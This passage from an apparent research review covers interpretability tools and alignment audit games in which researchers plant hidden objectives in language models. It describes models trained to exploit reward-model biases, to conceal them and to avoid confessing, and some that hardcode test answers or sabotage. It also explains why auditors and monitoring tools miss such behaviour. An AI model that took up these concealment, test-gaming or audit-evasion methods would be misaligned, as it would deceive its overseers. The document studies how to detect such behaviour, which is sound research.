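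They also gave the verbalizer activations that correspond to no text. For an analogy like "Chicago is to Illinois as Houston is to Texas", they added the activations for "Illinois" and "Houston" and subtracted the one for "Chicago". At the most informative position, 80–87% of explanations named the missing fourth word. When they kept only the analogies where the third word's activation never produced the answer by itself, the figure was still 77–82%.

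These explanations contain information that the text doesn't, so the strong version of the objection is wrong. But a secret word is an unusually easy target, because fine-tuning makes the model represent one concept repeatedly. An auditor can look for a recurring word, and it doesn't matter much if the sentences around it are false. The method performed worse on models whose fine-tuning had made them broadly misaligned. Blasi Núñez and colleagues report that it beat a baseline without access to the models' internals but not the best existing methods for comparing models.

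### Changing what the verbalizer learns

Changing the reward is one way to make single claims more reliable. Lek and colleagues did this with Flow-NLA, their denoising method. Ordinary training raised the share of unsupported claims by up to 11 percentage points above its level after the warm start, while Flow-NLA kept it near or below that level. For two of the three models, though, Flow-NLA's explanations were slightly worse than ordinary ones at predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Lek and colleagues also didn't run a flip test, so the average improvement may not apply to the claims an auditor cares about.

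Denamganaï proposes training against rival accounts directly. A standard loss for this kind of comparison is:

loss = max(0, margin − score of the true account + score of the best rival)

With a margin of 0.05, a true account that scores 0.80 and a rival that scores 0.79 give a loss of 0.04. The loss reaches zero only when the true account leads by at least the margin. Ordinary training has no such term, so it does not reward separating "trademark" from "copyright". There are no results yet. The method requires someone to know which account is true, which is easy for claims about a conversation and very hard for claims about a model's plans.

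The closest method with results is from Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They trained a model to reconstruct the source text from an activation and generated eight attempts for each activation. They scored each attempt on whether another model could use it to answer questions about the source, and on how many names and numbers matched. They then trained the first model to prefer higher-scoring attempts over lower-scoring ones.

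For one 8-billion-parameter model, the score on questions about details rose from 0.500 to 0.624 after four rounds. Training on the better attempts alone helped only slightly, so comparing them with worse ones seems to matter. But the share of heavily repetitive outputs also rose, from 0.6% to 28.4%. Because the goal was to recover the source text, this method is open to the text-rewriting objection.

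### Changing the model instead

Dingeto argues that it's better to train the model under study, so that the content an auditor wants to check is easy to read from its activations. The method, called RECAP, adds linear probes to the model's training. The researcher chooses some content in advance, and the probes have to predict it from the activations at one layer:

total loss = prediction loss + *w* × probe loss

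The weight *w* sets how strongly training pushes the model to keep the content readable. A model and its probes might adapt to each other, so Dingeto tests the result with new probes trained afterwards.

In the made-up stories, the new probes recovered the chosen content perfectly, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001. New NLAs trained on these models also described the chosen content almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared.

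The results were more mixed for Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The chosen content was whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. Probes could read this very well, with an increase in prediction loss too small to distinguish from zero. But only 44–46% of the words stated by a new verbalizer were true, compared with about 6% without RECAP.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that write rationales for their answers. Training made the relevant information readable from the models' internal states, but their rationales could still describe a different algorithm from the one in the verified claim. The paper argues that closing the gap requires a reward applied directly to the generated text.

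Dingeto therefore suggests using the probes to check the verbalizer's claims. On Pythia, a probe scored a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time with RECAP and 82.3% without it. In a harder test, an adversary replaced true words in the explanations with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. These words lowered the score about 87% less than random false words would, so the score was nearly useless for detecting them. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95.2% of the time with RECAP, but only 50.8% without it.

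This is the strongest result for checking single claims, but it holds only under narrow conditions. RECAP gave no advantage for words that the researcher hadn't chosen, so, like any probe, it is weak when an auditor doesn't know what to look for. Keeping 512 words readable instead of 64 raised the prediction loss by 0.14 to 0.20, a substantial increase. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, although applying the probe loss at every tenth step preserved much of it.

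RECAP also shows only what a model stores. When Dingeto altered activations that held the chosen content, the model's behavior barely changed. A model could store accurate information where the probes read it but base its behavior on something else.

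## Experiments with human readers

The tests of single claims used reconstructors, probes and language models as judges, but in many audits a person has to read the explanation and decide what to do about it. A more readable explanation could improve this person's understanding, which researchers measure by asking people to predict what the model will do. It could also make them more confident, or better at noticing that the model is wrong. These effects are easy to confuse because someone who understands an explanation will usually feel that it has helped. But an auditor who becomes more confident without getting better at spotting errors is worse off.

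### A model people could predict but not correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear formula that multiplied each input by a fixed dollar amount and added up the results. Participants used a version with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw either the whole formula or only the price it predicted. Everyone got the same facts about the same apartments, and the two versions predicted the same price for nearly all of them, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

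In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed its predictions best, so a short, visible formula improved understanding. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input version, though this difference did not reappear in the second experiment. But they did not follow the model more closely, even though copying it would on average have improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments.

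To test error detection, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 and made the predicted price far too high. People who could see the formula corrected for this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, had the same result. The number of inputs had no strong effect on error detection.

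The researchers suspect that the visible formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The effect disappeared in an experiment where 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It also disappeared in a final experiment with 800 people, when a warning pointed out the unusual apartment. An auditor could easily write down their expectations first, but someone can only give a warning if they already know which case is unusual.

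This experiment is old, and it tested laypeople on a formula anyone could check by hand. However, the formula was short, readable and completely faithful, which explanations of language models rarely are. Seeing it still didn't help people notice a large mistake.

### Cues that nobody suspects

It is harder for an explanation to reveal something the reader has never thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on false cues, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told some participants about the possible false cues but not others. A control group saw only the model's predictions.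 The rest also saw a heat map of important pixels, the most influential training images, or scores for how much the model relied on concepts chosen in advance.

Among people who didn't know about the cues, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people a little warier, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so people did not clearly reject the model. Those who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a median rating of 3. Among people who knew about the cues, only the group with concept scores rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. Concept scores exist only for concepts that somebody has thought to test, so they have the same limitation as a probe.

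*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues, but it relies on a new metric rather than an experiment with people. The methods in both papers also predate SAEs and NLAs, so the results may not apply to these newer methods.

In separate measurements without participants, Adebayo and colleagues also found that heat maps often highlighted the hospital tag even when the model didn't rely on it. A reader could easily mistake such a map for proof of a fault.

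### One neuron, several meanings

Readability can also make people confident in an explanation that is wrong. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this happens with BERT, an early language model from Google. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten from a given source that activated a neuron most strongly. (By "neuron" they meant one of the 768 entries in the activation for a whole sentence.)

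The sentences from the question site Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs, so a reader might confidently label it "questions about song lyrics". But the top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because each dataset suggests a clear meaning but the meanings differ. The neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 different meanings across the four datasets.

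The illusion arises partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and sentences from the same source cluster together. The ten sentences that activate any direction most strongly therefore tend to resemble each other, whether or not the direction represents anything. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. So a clear pattern was no evidence that a neuron meant more than a random direction. Similarly, a good readability score for an SAE is not evidence that the underlying network has learned anything. Some annotators reported more than twice as many patterns per set as others, which suggests that they were partly seeing what they expected to see.

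The illusion may be weaker for SAE features, which fire more selectively than single entries of an activation. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that the frequency of some words rose or fell steadily along the same direction in all four sources, so not every meaning was illusory. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *SAEBench* takes the texts for writing and scoring a label from the same collection of web pages, so a label could score well there and still be wrong for transcripts of an AI agent at work.

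### People reading a language model's reasoning

Most recent experiments use explanations that a language model writes alongside an answer, rather than explanations of its activations. Apart from audit games, there seems to be very little research in which people use SAE features, neuron labels or NLA text to find misbehavior. The experiments on written explanations are the closest substitute, because NLA text is also fluent English that may be false.

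*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured understanding and confidence separately. Twenty-eight people saw GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and predicted its answers to variations (for example, whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car rather than a car). Adding GPT-4's explanation raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, a gain that small could easily be due to chance. Some people switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in the explanation.

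Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested error detection. Their participants were high school graduates, who judged an AI's answers to science and math problems that most of them couldn't solve. Each person saw eight answers, of which four were wrong, and each of the five groups had 25 people:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
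| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for both sides help. The figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for full reasoning, which made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust, was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%). The groups were also small, with about 100 judgments behind each figure for wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is only about as large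 as its standard error.

In the clearest result, people accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly when they said the full reasoning had helped them see how the AI reached its answer. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Some may have called the reasoning helpful because they already agreed with the answer, but either way, an auditor's feeling of understanding an explanation is poor evidence that the explanation is right.

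*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Removing such contradictions to make an explanation more readable would also remove a sign that the answer may be wrong.

Whether readers notice an error also depends on what kind it is. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI-written moral judgment about a picture and a short text, after inserting an error into the reasoning behind most of them. Readers noticed a contradiction 69% of the time and an invented detail 66% of the time, but a missing important step only 39% of the time. When the reasoning had no error, 15.5% still reported one. These results count against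 short explanations, because a preference for shortness encourages omissions. Some of the omissions may have been harmless, though, since readers could have thought the missing step too obvious to mention.

On a seven-point scale, people who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12, almost as high as the 3.23 from people who read flawless reasoning. People who noticed an error rated it at 1.99. Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5% but didn't change how much people said they trusted the system. These shares appear to include people who read flawless reasoning, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

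People sometimes catch errors best in the format they find easiest to read. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people GPT-5's solutions to problems in six formats, some with an error inserted. People rated plain step-by-step reasoning the easiest to understand and also did best with it, finding the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raising false alarms on 7.7% of correct solutions. Slightly more people preferred a format that lays out a plan first, but people using that format found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct solutions. The shortest format, which gave the answer directly without step-by-step reasoning, did little better than the plan-first format, at 60.0% and 12.5%.

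These percentages are imprecise because each person did the error-finding task on only one problem, giving at most 50 judgments per format. The gap between 7.7% and 19.2% may be a difference of three false alarms. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, which makes an error in one of them easier to spot.

### Language models as stand-in readers

Most readability scores for features come from language models rather than people. In *SAEBench*, the judge is GPT-4o mini, which gets a label and 14 texts, 10 of them random and 4 on which the feature fires. A judge that ignored the label and always answered "doesn't fire" would be right about 71% of the time, so the average of 0.839 that Chanin reported is only a modest improvement over ignoring the label.

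Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call it self-referential to have language models both write the explanations and grade them. Researchers who check features by hand typically look at about a hundred, while a sparse autoencoder usually has at least 16,384. Kim and colleagues built a tool that directs people to the features most worth checking, partly by comparing labels from several language models, but they have tried it with only three experts.

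Language models agree fairly well with people about which features are readable. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people and models had to spot the text that didn't belong with the others. The scores of five language models correlated with human scores at 0.64 to 0.84 across 56 features, compared with 0.87 between two people on 40 features. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that a language model agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another, and *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) justified its use of a language model as judge with a test on three graduate students and 100 features. These checks are small, and they test only whether a pattern or label fits some texts, not whether a reader would catch a model's mistake.

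Language models may also get more out of an explanation than people do, so an explanation that is clear enough for a language model can still be of little use to a person. Hong and Roth's language-model judges improved by about 15 to 30 percentage points when they saw explanations, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison is rough because the judges could apparently decline to guess. The judges also matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studied SAEs for images, reports that automated scores correlated with human ones, but that the automated system was better than people at writing explanations and predicting activations from them.

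Experiments with human readers will matter less if AI agents do more of the reading in audits, but the agents' ability to detect errors would need testing too. The six AI models that Park and colleagues tested caught only 30–68% of missing steps. A prompt specifically about omissions raised detection to 90% but also produced false alarms on half of the flawless explanations.

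## Audit games with planted behavior

An auditor has to decide where to look and form the right hypothesis, as well as judge individual answers and explanations. An audit game tests this whole process. One team plants a behavior in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it.

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model is fine or the auditor missed something. In an audit game, the organizers know what they planted, so they can grade every report. They can also repeat the game with different tools and compare success rates to measure directly how much the tools help.

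### Planting a motive

Planting a habit is fairly easy, but an auditor usually wants to know the reason behind a habit, and training a model to act in a certain way doesn't determine the reason. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, found a way around this using reward models. A reward model imitates human ratings, and developers use its scores to train language models. It makes mistakes, which a language model can learn to exploit. The researchers wanted a model that would do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. They started from Claude 3.5 Haiku:

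1. They wrote fictional documents about an Oxford study that had found 52 biases in reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They trained the model on these documents until it believed them.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases.
3. They trained it to keep quiet about this, partly by including prompts designed to make it reveal its objective.
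4. They checked whether it also exploited the other five biases, which it had only read about. It did, and it also exploited new biases that it learned about from news articles in the prompt.

The last step gives the game its ground truth. A model that had only picked up 47 habits would not be expected to adopt five more. The trained model also followed the biases of reward models more than those of other groups, such as mathematicians, so it wasn't just suggestible.

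This ground truth is about behavior and training, though. Marks and colleagues say a model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing that objective across many settings, whether or not it represents the objective internally. An audit game can therefore show that a tool led someone to the right conclusion, but not that the tool's description of any particular activation was faithful.

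### Four teams and one secret

Four teams then investigated the model. To win, a team had to attribute one odd behavior (ending poems with verses about the poem itself) to the model's knowledge of reward model biases, and identify more than 90% of the biases. The hours below run until a team discovered that the model had this knowledge:

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
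| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Prefilled answers, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | No discovery | 14+ | 70+ |

In a prefilled answer, the investigator writes the opening words and the model continues from them. Team 3 opened answers with a "hidden scratchpad" in which the model was about to list what it should not mention. Some continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study.

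Team 1's result looks like a major success for SAEs. A researcher on the team ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and read the labels and example texts of the active features. One feature fired on documents about reward model biases. This led the researcher to the planted documents, which made up only 0.01% of the 4.5 million pretraining texts the teams received.

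The table is weak evidence that SAEs helped, however. The organizers had planned a single team with SAEs, but one researcher in New York solved the game before most of the California-based team was awake. They therefore split the team into one with that researcher and anyone who had seen the solution, and one with everyone else. The 1.5 hours is therefore the time of the fastest person in a larger group. The other team with SAEs took longer than the team without them. Team 3 also never used its access to the model's weights, so the clearest difference between it and Team 4 is that Team 3 had the training data. (Team 4 also came from outside Anthropic.)

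Marks and colleagues later found that a much simpler tool could have replaced Team 1's SAE. They used a small open-source model to search the training data for texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and a planted document was the 20th closest match. This search doesn't use the model under investigation, so it can't reveal anything hidden inside that model. The SAE may likewise have linked the sentence to the documents only because both were about badly behaved AI.

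But the SAE worked in cases where searching failed. When the model said that wedding rings are often made of gold and added gold's atomic number, a feature for reward model biases was the 18th most active of a million. Nothing in that answer resembles the planted documents. On the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, only 83 features were active in more than 90% of ordinary conversations, and two of those were about reward model biases. An auditor could read 83 labels in a few minutes. This is decent evidence that an SAE can reveal hidden knowledge, although the researchers already knew which features to look for.

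Anthropic researchers have since repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and investigators who can only talk to that version also fail to uncover its planted behavior.

### An SAE that had never seen the documents

Human teams can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start over any number of times. An agent with conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. If runs succeed independently, four runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, so much of the difficulty was probably in recognizing a correct finding among wrong ones.

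Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning the game. But the sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped only if its training data included the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later replayed the game, report that agents in the 2025 experiments failed when their SAE was trained on text without those documents.

The earlier calculation about rare features would predict this, because nothing in training favors creating a feature for something the training text never mentions. Even if such a feature existed, a person or language model would label it from the texts on which it fires, and those would not include the revealing ones.

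This is a serious problem for audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE may work mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating data. If a developer already has the incriminating documents, an ordinary search may find them with less effort. If the misbehavior came from many small influences that no document states outright, there may be nothing for the SAE to learn from.

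### The same game with text explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the game to test whether an NLA, which turns activations directly into English, could avoid this dependence. They trained both an NLA and an SAE on general text without the planted documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the investigator, partly because it didn't know about the original game. They gave it different combinations of tools, including conversation with the model, a search of the training data, the SAE and the NLA.

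| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Success rose | No reliable improvement |
| Only the part with the planted documents | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable improvement |

The figures in the first row come from a summary by Anthropic, which calls the game a toy model of misalignment and advises caution. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the response, and found text describing the behavior as a known reward model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying bias.

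More data sometimes made the agents perform worse. Agents with all the data did worse than agents with only the pretraining data, because the agents tended to assume that misalignment comes from later stages of training and searched there when they could. With only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA was nearly a distraction.

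The NLA also helped with only half of the task. Agents had to find the root cause and as many of the resulting behaviors as possible. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of behaviors they found, but mostly helped them connect a behavior they had already noticed to its cause.

The result also does not prove that NLA text is faithful. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contain the fictional Oxford study. When it outputs "reward model bias", the phrase may come from the activation, or it may come from the verbalizer's own knowledge of the study, triggered by an activation about a strange recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the success as NLA training drawing out the model's latent knowledge. The auditor gets a useful lead either way, but the text accurately describes the activation only if the phrase came from it.

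The researchers found that the 2025 grading rules gave too little credit to reports whose evidence came from the model's internals, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. They then adjusted the rules until the grader agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports. The added clause seems reasonable, since a correct finding shouldn't need a training document to support it, but it probably favors NLAs over tools that only search.

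Someone who picked the layer or checkpoint by FVE alone could also easily have ended up with an NLA that missed the root cause. Mentions of reward model biases generally rose during this NLA's training but spiked about halfway through, which the researchers can't explain. Explanations from an NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models, though they often mentioned particular biases.

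### Fifty-six models instead of one

Testing tools on one planted objective can't show which ones work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors, such as constant flattery, are obvious. Others appear only in certain situations, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising everything written by people who say they work at Anthropic.

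The study trained 56 models, one for each combination of fourteen behaviors, two methods of planting and two of concealment. Half of the models learned their behavior from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 fictional documents that describe it. Each model then learned to conceal its behavior. Some only imitated answers that did not reveal it, while others were also penalized for answers that admitted to it.

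The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model in each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
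| --- | --- | --- |
| None (chat alone) | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User messages with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three without generated prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text instead of answering a user. The user-message tool has it write what a user might say next. Both can get around concealment because the model learned to withhold the hidden information only when responding as an assistant. With generated prompts, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once, and the investigator reads all the results.

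The three best tools don't use the model's internals. SAEs and the logit lens, which converts an activation into a prediction of the next word, provided little benefit for any group of models. The best tools that use internals were activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and a method that steers the model towards the kind of answer it gives when prefilled. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors.

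This was a fairly limited test of SAEs. The investigator saw features from 50 fixed prompts and, unlike Team 1, couldn't run the SAE on text it chose. Goodfire had trained the SAE for the original Llama model, so it had presumably not been trained on the planted material. In the 2025 experiments, an SAE trained without such material had failed too. *AuditBench* didn't include an NLA, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

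SAEs did make a large difference in at least one case. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For the version planted with documents and trained only to imitate discreet answers, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With the SAE, the investigator noticed features about regulation and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. But the investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with two of the tools that used generated prompts.

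### Success depends on how the behavior got there

How the behavior was planted mattered about as much as which tool investigators used. Across all tools, they succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned the behavior from documents and then been trained to imitate discreet answers. The rate was only 22.2% with models that had learned it from demonstrations and been penalized for confessing.

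The best tool, text completion with generated prompts, succeeded 86.6% of the time for the easiest group and 82.6% for models that had learned from documents but been penalized for confessing. It lost almost all of its advantage for the hardest group, where 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. This is presumably because models that learned from documents about their own behavior can produce similar documents when asked to continue a text, while models that learned from conversations have no such documents to reproduce.

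Tools that use a model's internals showed a similar pattern. For the easiest group, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference for models that had learned from demonstrations and imitated discreet answers, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points for both groups with penalties. The average includes honesty steering, which reduced success, so it understates how well the better tools worked. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools only on models without penalties, so the tools may have been less suitable for the others.

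The reward-model-bias game also used documents, so its results may be too optimistic for other kinds of misalignment. Even the hardest *AuditBench* models may be unrealistically easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a behavior that emerges gradually from ordinary training could spread much more widely.

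A tool that works regardless of how a behavior got into a model would be very valuable. One candidate is introspection adapters, which Anthropic described in April 2026 and which train a model to report behaviors it learned during fine-tuning. Anthropic says the method generalizes to models fine-tuned in very different ways. An obvious test of this would be to try it on models that were penalized for confessing, since it relies on the model's own reports.

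### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without an investigator, by giving a language model each tool's output and asking whether the output revealed the hidden behavior or at least gave a useful clue to it. Some tools did well on this test but failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

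**Investigator agents underuse their tools.** In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Agents with prefilling often made the model begin with words it would probably have said anyway. Another version of text completion automatically generates 100 prompts, so the agent doesn't need to persist or think of good inputs. On behaviors that this version reliably revealed, agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time.

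**Noisy tools distract agents.** Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. They identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but identified models with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Honesty steering was worse, because steered models often reported misalignment they didn't have, which agents then investigated.

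**Relevant evidence doesn't by itself lead to the right hypothesis.** Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature for programming-contest input and output formats, which is clearly related, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Clues like this are much easier to interpret when you already know the answer.

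This last problem is a reason to be wary of readability scores. The label on the programming feature was readable and may well have been accurate, but the agent still failed to make use of it. A score that tests whether someone can match a label to texts would not detect this failure. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, so a stronger agent might have made better use of the same label.

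### What the games don't count

These success rates are mostly unaffected by false alarms. An *AuditBench* investigator can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, and none of the 56 models is free of planted behavior, so a tool that often leads to false accusations can score as well as one that never does. An agent also gets no credit for finding a real fault that the original Llama model already had.

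*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include benign models. A person working with an automated auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. This is encouraging, but two benign models are too few to show that false positives are rare. A method that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time. This game was also easier than the others because the saboteurs hadn't learned to conceal what they were doing.

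Mistakes in planting a behavior can also affect the results. In the first version of *AuditBench*, an error in the training data caused many of the models penalized for confessing to write the user's reply after their own answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found this by scanning over 11,000 transcripts, then retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. An unintended quirk like this could distract investigators or help them tell that someone had tampered with the model.

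### How the rankings compare

The *AuditBench* results fit poorly with a preference for short explanations. The most useful tool returns up to 100 responses of up to 128 tokens each, or as many as 12,800 tokens per call. It doesn't reconstruct any activation, and its output is readable only in the sense that ordinary text is. A researcher who ranked tools by brevity or reconstruction fidelity would not have chosen it.

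Some shortening does help. Raw SAE output was too long and noisy for agents, so Sheshadri and colleagues removed features about grammar and formatting, then scored each token from 0 to 1 on how well its active features fitted a common theme. Of the cutoffs they tried, 0.4 produced the most useful evidence. Lower cutoffs let through too much noise and higher ones removed too many tokens that contained clues, so the shortest and most coherent output was not the most useful. The researchers measured usefulness with a language model's judgment of the evidence rather than with full investigations.

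In the replay, NLAs rather than SAEs helped agents find the root cause, although a rough comparison suggests that SAEs give shorter descriptions and often reconstruct activations better. By the earlier formula, an SAE with a million features, 100 of them active at once, needs about 2,700 bits per activation if each strength takes 7 bits. An NLA explanation of 500 tokens needs up to 8,300 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. The GPT-2 SAE described earlier had an FVE of 0.93, while NLAs typically reach 0.6 to 0.8. These figures come from different models. NLAs are easier to read, since nobody has to interpret a list of features.

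But readability alone doesn't determine how the tools rank. Honesty steering also produces ordinary English, yet it had the worst effect on success of any tool in *AuditBench*. Its fluent false confessions were probably harmful because the agents could understand them and took them seriously.

None of these studies measured all four criteria for the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues measured uplift for 12 tools but didn't report reconstruction, description length or a separate readability score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured reconstruction, writing quality and uplift, but their main tests of reconstruction and writing used NLAs for different models or layers than the one in the game. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured both FVE and the recovery of planted secret words with the same NLAs. They found that an NLA could usually be reused on a lightly fine-tuned model with little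 loss of FVE, and that further training on the differences between models' activations made it better at revealing secret words it hadn't trained on. But they measured recovery by counting how often the word appeared in the text, and didn't test whether an investigator with no prior suspicions would have noticed it.

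## Unplanted behavior and audits before release

In an audit game, the cause of the behavior is known because somebody planted it. When a model misbehaves on its own, nobody knows the true cause, and a tool that uncovers planted secrets may not explain ordinary mistakes. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a way to test tools on unplanted behavior by changing the prompt and seeing whether the behavior changes too.

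### Predicting what an edit will do

Their method, called CHIVE, works like this:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and pick out unexpected behavior.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collect 30 responses to each version, and measure how often the behavior still occurs.
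4. Have a language model judge how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and drop the investigations that score poorly.

In one investigation, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of error. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 did. The error rate was still 93% when the function appeared without the rest of the script, and 73% when a comment explained what the parameters did. Gemma seems to have relied on the parameter names rather than the arithmetic.

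Each experiment then becomes a test question. An AI agent reads the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit changes the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15, so the right answer is rarely in doubt. Hong and Roth gave people a similar task, but with explanations written by the model itself.

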